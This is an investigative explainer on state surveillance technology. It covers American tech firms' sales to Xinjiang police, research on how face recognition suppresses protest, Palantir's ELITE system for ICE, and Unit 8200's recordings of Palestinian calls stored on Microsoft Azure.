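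IBM said it ended its relationship with Landasoft in 2014 and has refused to sell to the Xinjiang and Tibet police since 2015. It also said it could find no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau. The leaked emails indicate that IBM's Chinese agents did sell i2 to police there. Both could be true, since a company's records may not show where resellers' products end up. IBM is hardly responsible for a copy that Landasoft sold after the relationship ended, but it is more responsible for its earlier decision to license Landasoft to sell i2 to the police. In an August 2009 pamphlet, IBM cited the previous month's riots and promised Chinese officials technology to "ensure urban safety and stability".

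The Associated Press's *Detailed findings from AP investigation* (2025) sets out the evidence against many other companies, most of them American. The table gives some of the main findings and the replies.

| Company | What the Associated Press reported | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dell | In 2019, promoted a laptop for Chinese police with "all-race recognition"; with VMware, sold cloud software and storage to police, or to bodies that gave them data, in Xinjiang and Tibet as late as 2022 | Conducts "rigorous due diligence" on export controls |
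| Nvidia | Helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to cameras until US sanctions; said in 2022 that two other surveillance firms used its chips | Those two relationships have ended; does not work with Chinese police |
| Intel | Worked with a fingerprint company that sold to Xinjiang police | No technical work with that company since 2024; would act on "credible misuse" |
| Microsoft | Police systems in Xinjiang ran its software; Landasoft opened a cloud account in 2018 | Did not knowingly provide software for updates to the main police system; Landasoft signed up through a self-service portal |
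| Amazon Web Services | Landasoft opened a cloud account in 2018 | Landasoft used "very limited" services, briefly, and not for the software in the crackdown |
| Thermo Fisher | Until August 2025, advertised DNA kits to Chinese police as suited to "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans" | The kits cannot tell ethnic groups apart; stopped sales in Xinjiang in 2021 and Tibet in 2024 |
| Oracle | Police systems in Xinjiang ran its software | Did not comment on the record |

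Several companies repeated the police's own vocabulary in their marketing, including "key persons", the official term for people on blacklists. Such marketing is better evidence of a company's intentions than the sale of a database or chip to a Chinese customer, because those products have many uses. The companies that replied generally said they had obeyed the law, and they may be right. The US ban on police equipment, which dates from the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, does not cover many newer or general-purpose products. Raj Bhala, an expert on trade law, told Kang that such sales fell into "the kind of gray area that we put in exams".

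Kang concludes that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. That describes the early years better than the present. Sales slowed considerably after 2019 because of sanctions and public anger, and Chinese companies have built on the American systems and partly replaced them. But procurement records show that the police still rely on Nvidia and Intel chips.

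In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the network equipment maker Cisco over the Golden Shield, China's national police system for tracking people and monitoring the internet. They alleged that Cisco had customised its products to help the police find Falun Gong members, whom officers then tortured. A Cisco presentation from 2008 claimed that its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. Cisco denied wrongdoing and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*, said it did not customise products to facilitate repression.

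The US Supreme Court ended the case on 23 June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) explains that the judges held 6 to 3 that courts cannot create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, an old law that lets foreigners bring some claims over violations of international law. They also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting. The ruling concerned what the two statutes allow, so Cisco won without a court deciding whether the allegations were true. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* objects that the judges could have sent the case back for lower courts to examine the evidence. Its author had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs.

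Congress could still force companies to disclose more. After the Associated Press published its investigation, Senator Josh Hawley said "we're going to have to subpoena these people" (*Lawmakers and activists call for action after AP reveals US tech role*).

### Whether surveillance changes behaviour

The evidence from Xinjiang is mostly testimony. Many former residents said they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours or on social media. Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher whom officials assigned to collect information on her neighbours, told Kang that attendance at her compound's compulsory flag-raising ceremony fell from 400 to just over 100 as the police arrested residents. Surveillance and mass detention arrived together in Xinjiang, so their effects are hard to separate.

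Researchers have better data for China as a whole. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared purchases of face recognition with local unrest. It used records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and about 3 million government contracts from a Ministry of Finance database. The contracts included 28,023 between public security agencies and face-recognition firms.

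They first found that unrest leads police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), the police's AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes AI's effect on unrest hard to measure, because a simple comparison between places could make it look as if face recognition caused protests.

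The researchers got around this by using the weather. When unrest breaks out somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether it also breaks out elsewhere. They calculated how much unrest the weather would predict in each prefecture, and then checked whether the same weather produced less unrest where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, they estimated:

unrest = a × AI stock + b × weather + c × (weather × AI stock) + controls

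Here "weather" means the unrest that the weather predicts, and the AI stock is all the AI the police had bought by the end of the previous quarter. If AI helps to suppress unrest, c should be negative. With all controls included, b was 0.95 and c was −0.27. At an average level of AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in predicted unrest came with a 0.95 rise in actual unrest. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI than average, the rise was 0.68, about a quarter less.

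When the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools. This last result makes it less likely that places with more AI were calmer just because their governments were richer or more modern.

The finding is still rather fragile, because in the basic version of the calculation c was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. Police purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, so some other difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. Censorship could also have kept some unrest out of the news reports, though the researchers found similar patterns for more and less sensitive kinds of event. They do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. The study also provides little evidence about Xinjiang, because its main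 analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for nearly 40% of that region's police AI contracts.

A newer study supports the distinction between cameras and face recognition. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras and compared them with the locations of 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Camera density alone was not reliably linked to the number of protests in a city. In the most heavily monitored places, fewer protests took place within about 200 metres of cameras, though some may have moved a few streets away. These are correlations, from which the researchers infer that face recognition lets the police stop organisers before a protest grows.

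The Chinese government introduced the Golden Shield surveillance system in stages, so *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) could compare changes in counties that already had it with changes in those still waiting. The study covered about 2,860 counties and 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. Surveillance increased arrests of activists and spending on local security, and it reduced spending on welfare and other public goods. Xu argues that a government that can't tell its determined opponents from other discontented citizens has to spend money on winning general support, while one that can identify them finds it cheaper to arrest them. The list of detentions, which draws on the work of human rights groups, is incomplete, but comparing each county with itself over time reduces the problem. A fall in protests may therefore mean that the police have arrested the organisers, rather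 than that citizens have become more content.

The effect on everyone else may not last. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan used two national surveys that coincided with pilot surveillance projects. They found that new surveillance made people considerably more compliant at first, but the effect faded as people got used to it and reconsidered the risk of breaking the rules. Adding more surveillance did not restore the effect. This suggests that surveillance alone is not enough to control people permanently, at least where the police do not also detain people on the scale seen in Xinjiang.

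### Language models and the state's hold on AI companies

The Xinjiang platform predates the current language models, which Chinese authorities have since begun to use. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), examines how newer AI systems affect human rights in China. CNN's account of the report describes systems that predict public demonstrations and monitor the moods of prison inmates. CNN also notes that many of the systems were already well documented, so the report is partly evidence that older practices are spreading.

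In the report's clearest test, researchers used 200 images and found that Chinese language models censor politically sensitive pictures as well as text, according to StratNews Global's *China Turns AI Into Global Control Machinery*. Other AI systems already scan and delete online posts within seconds. In an interview for CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), Fergus Ryan, the report's lead author, argued that the state is going beyond deletion and using these models to shape what people believe. The image test can't show how often people believe a chatbot or whether the police read their conversations with it.

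The Chinese state has several ways to make AI companies cooperate. It owns some of them, including CETC. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires internet companies to allow more surveillance of their networks and submit their equipment to security reviews, according to Noema. The National Intelligence Law, adopted the same year, obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. In Xinjiang, regional rules also require telecoms, internet, finance and delivery companies to register customers under their real names, which makes it much easier to combine their records.

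Many companies work for the police willingly because it is good for business. Beraja and colleagues found that face-recognition firms produced about 49% more software in the two years after their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. The increase included commercial products, and the firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. These contracts can give a firm money and access to large amounts of police data, both of which help it build better products.

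The police in Xinjiang also went beyond their formal powers. Human Rights Watch points out that Chinese law generally allows only crime investigators to search a phone, and only for a specific case with a warrant, yet former residents described officers demanding phones without showing a warrant. China has no independent courts, so a company that received an unlawful demand for data would have nowhere to challenge it. Yahoo lost its case against the US government, but it was able to argue before judges who could have ruled in its favor.

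## Palantir and US immigration enforcement

Officials in Xinjiang combined records from police, banks and phone companies on a single platform. In the United States, separate agencies hold such records, and Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 partly to limit how far the government could combine them. Since 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, has been combining many of them with software from Palantir, a data analytics company. The software uses records that ICE already holds or can get elsewhere, and Palantir itself supplies little of the data.

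### What ICE bought

Palantir has worked with ICE since 2010. Since 2014 it has run the agency's Investigative Case Management system, which stores case files and lets agents look people up across many government databases. In April 2025 ICE added $30 million to that contract for the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS. According to OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*, which closely follows ICE's published justification, the agency wanted help choosing whom to arrest, with priority for violent criminals, affiliates of international gangs and people who had overstayed visas. It also wanted to track people who left the country on their own initiative and to manage each case from identification to removal.

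ICE avoided competitive bidding by citing an "urgent and compelling" need and arguing that only Palantir could deliver a prototype by September. The argument was plausible because Palantir's software already had security approval and connections to ICE's data, but it gets stronger with every contract ICE gives the company. The contract started at about $17 million in 2022, according to a WIRED article that Wancore reposted. *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* (Jamison, 2025) reported another $29.9 million in September 2025. *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026), an overview for the American Civil Liberties Union, reported that the contract had passed $145 million by March 2026.

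In October 2026, ICE cancelled a competition for the system that tracks visa screening and moved the system onto Palantir's software. The agency gave no price or schedule (Tang, 2026, *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*).

404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database* published a leaked internal page from spring 2025 in which Palantir explained why it took the work. The project had begun with a three-week trial to show agents the location and criminal record of people with final removal (deportation) orders. Palantir argued that better data would make enforcement more accurate and fair. It also warned staff that "there will be failures in the removal operations process" and that it could not address many of the risks. A spokeswoman called the leak unfortunate, which in effect confirmed that the page was genuine.

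The work was a change of direction for Palantir. In 2020 the company said it declined certain contracts because of the risk of "disproportionate immigration enforcement", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of a letter from New York City's comptroller.

### How a person becomes a lead

Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE) is a Palantir app that deportation officers use to find people. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed the app in January 2026, using internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, listed it in a public inventory of AI systems the same month. The leaked and official descriptions of ELITE differ considerably, and it is unclear which contract paid for it.

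The process starts with ICE's own files. According to the contract justification, the case system merges overlapping entries into one record per person and connects to a tool for tracking final orders of removal. Many addresses appear only in hard-to-read criminal records. According to DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, ELITE uses commercially available language models to extract them from rap sheets and warrants. So the AI that DHS acknowledges here is commercial software, not a secret model.

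Most of what is known about the next steps comes from ELITE's leaked user guide. The app adds addresses from other sources and gives a confidence score for each person's current address. The score doesn't measure the strength of the legal case for deporting the person. The app shows potential targets on a map, where an officer can filter them or draw a shape to select an area. The officer can also open a dossier with a person's name, photograph, date of birth and immigration number. According to 404 Media, officers build a list of targets, and supervisors approve the selections before a team goes out to make arrests.

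Officers also use ELITE's map to decide where to carry out sweeps. ICE agents testified to this in Oregon, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Feng and Stanley report testimony that the app showed how many people with an "immigration nexus" were in an area. The phrase covered anyone who had dealt with an immigration agency, including naturalised citizens, so a neighbourhood could look full of targets even if ICE had no power to deport many of them. For "special operations", the guide instructs users to turn off the filters and display every target in the dataset.

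The Migration Policy Institute thinks the government is linking databases both to arrest people on a large scale and to frighten others into leaving on their own. The second aim would come closer to population control than the arrests do, and ICE bought ImmigrationOS partly to count such departures. But this is the institute's interpretation, and the published contract terms list only the enforcement reasons.

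### The records that ICE joins

Besides ICE's own files, the guide refers to data from the Department of Health and Human Services, the agency that handles citizenship applications, and CLEAR, which is probably Thomson Reuters' commercial database. The Oregon testimony indicates that the health data includes records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Deportation officers may therefore have access to addresses that people gave to get medical care.

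ICE seems to be preparing to feed more data into Palantir's software. Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, found procurement records showing that ICE planned to spend millions more dollars to keep its access to data from LexisNexis, another large broker. ICE can feed this data into a Palantir platform. Knutson (2026), in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show*, says that internal ICE reports from July 2026 listed voter data from six states as "pending Palantir entry into ELITE". The reports were part of a search for illegal voting by non-citizens. ICE had received 50.6 million voter records from the Justice Department, and a DHS official had received another 48.4 million from other sources. Voter rolls should contain very few non-citizens, so adding them to a deportation map would mostly add citizens.

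There is less evidence about licence plates. Many local police forces use cameras from the company Flock, which report vehicles' locations in real time and allegedly predict where they will go next. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) describes incentives for local police to search such data for immigration enforcement. ICE's own plate-reading tool went into operation in September 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reported that in July 2026 ICE reclassified the tool as a pilot and deleted its entries on safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". Limited pilots are exempt from the government's minimum safeguards for high-impact AI.

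Officers can also identify people on the street with Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that Tech Policy Press lists among the DHS tools of concern. According to its guide, ELITE connects to platforms that record encounters, cases and detentions. A face scan or a plate reading could therefore become part of a lead, but this is an inference from how the systems connect, and the guide does not describe it.

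### The law on sharing between agencies

The Privacy Act restricts how agencies disclose personal records but allows exceptions, including "routine uses" that an agency has announced. A later law on computer matching requires agencies running programmes that compare their records to have a formal agreement, and to notify people and let them check the information before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, found no public matching agreement for ELITE and no clear sign that anyone had received notice, though they note that outsiders know too little about ELITE to say whether the matching law covers it.

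The health department agreed to share Medicaid data with ICE in 2025. The Associated Press reported the agreement that July, and a lawsuit forced the release of the documents the following January, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, barred ICE from using Medicaid data from states that had sued. In December he allowed the sharing of basic details, including addresses, but kept the block on more sensitive records. ELITE needs addresses more than any other data, so the remaining block gives the states limited protection.

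Tax records have stronger legal protection, and the dispute over them has produced the best figures on errors. In April 2025 the Treasury and DHS agreed that ICE could request taxpayers' addresses from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). ICE asked about 1.28 million people. According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*, the IRS could verify only 47,289 of them, under 4%. The IRS admitted that it had mistakenly given ICE extra address information for under 5% of those 47,289 people (at most about 2,360) when ICE's own was incomplete.

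Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly counted far more violations than the IRS did. The tax code requires a request to state the taxpayer's name and address, and she found many of ICE's requests deficient, JURIST (2026) reports. She concluded that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by disclosing addresses without confirming that ICE had supplied one, according to The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*. The two figures differ so much because the IRS counted the people about whom it disclosed too much, while the judge counted disclosures made without a legally required check; neither figure measures wrongful arrests.

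The federal appeals court in Washington has ruled once for each side. In February 2026 it refused to block the IRS-ICE agreement in a case brought by immigrant groups (Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026)). It reasoned that addresses are not "taxpayer return information", a specially protected category. But the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the case did not cover how the IRS had shared the data in practice.

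On 8 September the court ruled on that question, upholding Kollar-Kotelly's order stopping the sharing (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The IRS had accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field (CPA Practice Advisor, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). Those are the lengths of an American postcode, which can cover thousands of homes. A court in Massachusetts had separately blocked the sharing. The two appeal rulings are compatible because ICE may ask the IRS for someone's address but must already have one to put in the request. This rules out much of the bulk searching that ICE wanted.

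### Buying data without a warrant

ICE doesn't need another agency's permission to buy data from a broker. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past movements from a phone company. The police in that case had demanded the records, and government lawyers have argued that buying similar data on the open market is not a search, because any other customer could buy it. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the journalist Jason Koebler called the practice "a way to sidestep warrant requirements".

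In 2023 DHS's inspector general found that ICE and two other DHS agencies had broken the department's privacy rules when they bought phone location data. In 2024 the House of Representatives voted to stop law enforcement from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate didn't pass the bill. ICE has a better legal case for buying the address histories that ELITE uses than for buying phone locations. A home address reveals much less than months of someone's movements, so a court that required warrants for purchased location data might still let ICE buy addresses.

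ICE also has to justify how it uses an address. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* argues that relying on confidence scores raises questions about warrants and probable cause, the factual basis legally required for an arrest. The objection is more serious for sweeps than for a visit to a named person with a removal order, because officers in a sweep meet many people who were never on the list.

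### The case for the system

DHS says that ELITE's output is "limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format, and isn't a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect anyone. Officers check the output and make enforcement decisions after a full investigation. DHS therefore classed ELITE as not "high-impact", which exempts it from requirements such as testing before use, monitoring for harm and a way to appeal. Varoon Mathur, a former White House adviser on AI, told FedScoop that the classification was "jarring to see".

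The description may well be accurate for the language models that extract addresses, but it doesn't fit the app as a whole. The same inventory entry describes ELITE's outputs as "enriched leads", which officers use to coordinate operations, and the guide describes dossiers, maps and lists of targets. Even if a human makes every arrest decision, the software has a large influence on which homes officers visit.

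Palantir told EFF that ICE uses ELITE for "prioritized enforcement", to find likely addresses for specific people, such as those with removal orders or serious criminal charges. It described its role as integrating data that ICE could already access, under data-sharing agreements and the Privacy Act. It said permanent audit logs record how people use its tools, and it denied building a "master" database. EFF accepts that there may be no single database, but objects that an officer who can search many databases through one screen would hardly notice the difference.

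The guide and the Oregon testimony contradict Palantir's account of narrow targeting, at least for some operations. EFF also notes that nearly one in five ICE arrests were street arrests of Latino people with no criminal history or removal order. That is strong evidence about ICE's tactics but weaker evidence about ELITE, because officers can make street arrests without it.

Access controls have also seemed too loose for a system with this much personal data. Loftus (2026) interviewed five ICE officials in different regions for *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*. They said that ELITE came as standard on every deportation officer's phone. Some new officers had it before they passed their background checks. An audit log could show that one of them had looked up a neighbour, but only afterwards, and only if somebody read it. On its leaked page, Palantir had promised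 to work with ICE on its privacy assessments. According to Loftus, the government had still not published the legally required assessment for ELITE by September 2026.

There is no public figure for how often ELITE sends officers to the wrong address. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues list the app's accuracy, its exact data sources and how ICE trains officers to use it among the basic facts missing from the public record. Without those facts, someone ICE wrongly detains may be unable to find out whether the app caused the mistake.

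### How much was secret

The purchase was public, but details of how ICE used the software took longer to emerge. A federal spending database listed the ImmigrationOS addition on 11 April 2025, in a 248-character description, and ICE published its five-page justification within a week. 404 Media's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions* quotes an early entry in the procurement records that described the purpose as "complete target analysis of known populations".

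| What happened | When | When the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE added ImmigrationOS to Palantir's contract | April 2025 | April 2025 | Spending records and ICE's justification |
| ICE began using ELITE | 7 June 2025 | January 2026 | Leaked ICE material and sworn testimony |
| ICE agreed to receive Medicaid data | By July 2025 | July 2025; documents in January 2026 | News report, then a lawsuit |
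| ICE prepared voter data for ELITE | By July 2026 | October 2026 | Freedom-of-information lawsuit |
| Agents allegedly stored dossiers on people observing them | 2026 | October 2026 | Unsealed court filings |

Officials denied only some of this outright, most clearly the records on protesters. During an operation in Maine in January 2026, agents photographed people watching them, and one threatened to add an observer to a "nice little database". DHS repeatedly said no such database existed. In March, its lawyer told a court that a search had found no data on the two people suing and that the government didn't know what had happened to their photographs (Mother Jones, 2026). By June, officials had acknowledged collecting information on some protesters but still denied keeping a database to track citizens (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE denies having a protester database*).

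Filings unsealed in the same case in October allege that agents compiled dossiers on observers, with photographs and licence-plate numbers, and stored them in a system that Palantir hosts. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project identifies the system as Investigative Case Management, while Knutson identifies it as ELITE. If the allegation is true, DHS could still say that it had no database specifically for protesters, because the dossiers were in a database for criminal investigations.

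Palantir has also denied creating a protester database, and told WIRED that it hosts the software but doesn't control or retain the data. Knutson thinks the voter documents contradict this, since ICE was waiting for Palantir to enter the records. The documents suggest that Palantir's staff handle data more directly than the statement implies, but they don't show that the statement was false, because a contractor can load a customer's records without controlling how the customer uses them.

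Much of the written record is still not public. In June 2026 the legal group Just Futures Law sued for copies of the Palantir contracts, ImmigrationOS training material, agreements between agencies, and unredacted messages between ICE and the company, 404 Media reported.

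## Microsoft and the Israeli army's store of Palestinian phone calls

In August 2025, reporters revealed that the Israeli army kept recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Unit 8200, the army's equivalent of the NSA, had stored them since 2022 on Azure, the cloud platform through which Microsoft rents out storage, computing power and AI models. Microsoft said it had not known about the recordings. Seven weeks after the reports, it ended the unit's access to some services, saying that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

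### From suspects to everyone

Israel controls much of the Palestinian phone network and has long intercepted calls in Gaza and the West Bank. But Unit 8200 used to record only the calls of targets it had already chosen. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call.

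Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit from 2021 to 2024, wanted to record everyone else too. In 2015 young Palestinians, many of them unknown to the security services, had carried out a wave of attacks with knives and cars. Sariel wrote in a book that traditional intelligence agencies were helpless against an attacker who might not have had a plan the day before. An officer who served under him described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time". An early system, "noisy message", scanned Palestinians' text messages for suspicious words and gave each one a danger rating.

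Recordings take up far more space than texts. In November 2021, Sariel visited Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle and met its chief executive, Satya Nadella. According to the Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, which draws on leaked Microsoft files and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence, the unit planned to move as much as 70% of its data to Azure, including top secret material. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then built a separate, heavily protected area for it. The unit typically kept calls for about a month, or longer if needed, so when someone came under suspicion, an officer could listen to their earlier calls.

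The files suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, with less in Ireland. Some of it may have belonged to other units. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the calls alone at up to 8,000 terabytes. Unit 8200's internal slogan was "a million calls an hour". At that rate the unit would collect 720 million calls in a month, and 8,000 terabytes could hold more than eleven minutes of each. The store was therefore big enough for the slogan to be literally true, but that doesn't prove the unit ever reached that rate.

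This comes much closer to watching a whole population than PRISM did, because nobody had to choose a target before the recording began.

### Transcription, search and a model for spoken Arabic

No intelligence service could employ enough people to listen to all these calls, but AI helped the army process them. Six months before the call store became public, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reported, citing an Israeli intelligence officer, that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. Officers could then search the text for terms or patterns, such as two people giving each other directions, and check the results against the army's targeting systems to find a location.

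The army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models reached nearly 200 times its pre-war level in March 2024, five months after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The army bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it had no partnership with Israel's military.

The cost would not have been much of an obstacle. Processing 8,000 terabytes of calls with a small commercial model would cost about $6 million at the model's December 2026 price, not including the cost of writing out the transcripts.

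Accuracy is a bigger problem. One officer told Mednick and colleagues he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The army says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but going back to the original audio is an extra step that a busy officer may skip.

Unit 8200 has also built its own language model. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that the unit was training it on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people under surveillance, and The Jerusalem Post adds that the model learned Lebanese as well as Palestinian dialects. There is good evidence that the project existed, because a former military intelligence technologist who said he had overseen it discussed it in a public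 talk, according to Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. There is less evidence about its use, and +972 Magazine said only that it "could" speed up incrimination and arrest.

The model is an example of a state building its own AI for surveillance, mostly out of public view. But the reports describe a specialised tool whose main advantage was data that no commercial laboratory had, not a secret model that rivalled the frontier ones.

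### Arrests and air strikes

The evidence that the calls contributed to arrests and deaths comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. Three sources from Unit 8200 said the store had helped to prepare air strikes in Gaza. One said that before a strike on a person in a crowded area, officers would examine the calls of people nearby. That might have helped them judge the danger to civilians as well as find the target. According to other testimony, officers had used the recordings to research and identify people to bomb.

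Sources said the army used the recordings in the West Bank to blackmail and detain people, and to justify killings afterwards. One officer said that "when they need to arrest someone and there isn't a good enough reason", they find the excuse in the store of recordings. The same officer told +972 Magazine that almost nobody in the territories is "clean" in terms of what intelligence holds on them. If so, the army can put pressure on nearly anyone there, which is a form of population control as well as surveillance. But the articles did not trace any particular arrest or strike to a particular recording.

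Several of the same sources defended the system, saying it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The system did not prevent the attack of 7 October, and Sariel later resigned over the unit's part in that failure. The failure is only weak evidence against the system, because it initially focused on the West Bank and the attack came from Gaza.

The army said it worked with companies under "legally supervised agreements" and obeyed international law. It had earlier told Mednick and colleagues that AI produced targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy", and that analysts and high-ranking officers examined each target independently. After the August articles, it issued a broader denial, saying that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. Microsoft had publicly said otherwise three months earlier. According to the Guardian's *Microsoft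 investigates Israeli military’s use of Azure cloud storage* (2025), the army's statement surprised Microsoft executives because the storage contracts were not secret.

### The review that found nothing

Microsoft had started looking into its Israeli military business early in 2025, after press reports and protests by employees. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that Azure or its AI had helped target or harm people in Gaza. They also found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft confirmed that it supplied the ministry with cloud storage and AI services, including translation, and that it had given Israel limited emergency help to rescue hostages.

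Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) wrote in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that Microsoft had not named the outside firm or published its report, and would not say whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military.

Microsoft admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. In August, a spokesperson said that Microsoft had "no information" about the data in the customer's cloud environment. If that was also true in May, the review didn't cover the data the army kept on Azure, although readers would have assumed it did. That gap would be much larger than the ones Microsoft listed.

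### What Microsoft could have known

A cloud provider may be unable to read a customer's files, for example because the customer encrypts them and keeps the only key, or it may be able to read them but have promised not to. Microsoft relied on such a promise. Its president, Brad Smith, told staff on 25 September that the company does not look at customers' content in this type of investigation (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Such a rule makes sense because a hospital or bank would be unlikely to rent storage from a company that might read its records.

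However, Microsoft found evidence without listening to any calls. It announced a second review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, whose investigators used Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and emails. Within six weeks they had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Much of this evidence was probably available to the first review. The main difference was that reporters had since told Microsoft what to look for, and Smith thanked the Guardian for information from outside sources that the company "could not access".

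The leaked files also suggest that some people at Microsoft knew more about the project than others. Senior executives knew that Unit 8200 planned to move large amounts of classified intelligence to Azure. But at the 2021 meeting, Sariel seems to have mentioned "sensitive workloads" rather than phone calls. Engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Some employees in Israel, including veterans of the unit, appear to have known what the unit hoped to do with the data, and one source said this was not hard to work out.

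Microsoft disputes much of this. It said Nadella attended only the last ten minutes of the meeting, with no discussion of what the data contained, and that it had not built or advised on a surveillance system. It described the relationship as based on cybersecurity and denied that the project was secret. But according to internal records, Nadella called the partnership "so critical" and suggested moving gradually toward the 70% mark. Engineers were also told not to mention Unit 8200 by name.

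Nadella may well not have known about the calls. But the executives knew that the customer was an eavesdropping agency with more secret data than its own servers could hold, and they could have asked what the data was. Microsoft could have spoken freely, but it had not found out what the data was. This differs from the case of the PRISM companies, whose denials in 2013 were misleading because the law stopped them from describing what they knew.

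The May review also depended partly on assurances from staff in Israel, and by August some executives doubted that those staff had told them everything. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the second inquiry examined whether employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between the company and the army after 7 October. Some may also have held Israeli security clearances, which can oblige an employee to keep secrets from an employer. Executives who ask such employees what a customer is doing can get a false answer and repeat it in good faith.

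### After the cut-off

Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August articles, weeks before Microsoft disabled anything. Microsoft then disabled only specified subscriptions and kept supplying the ministry with other services. The Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had found that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Smith had been more careful, writing only that evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting.

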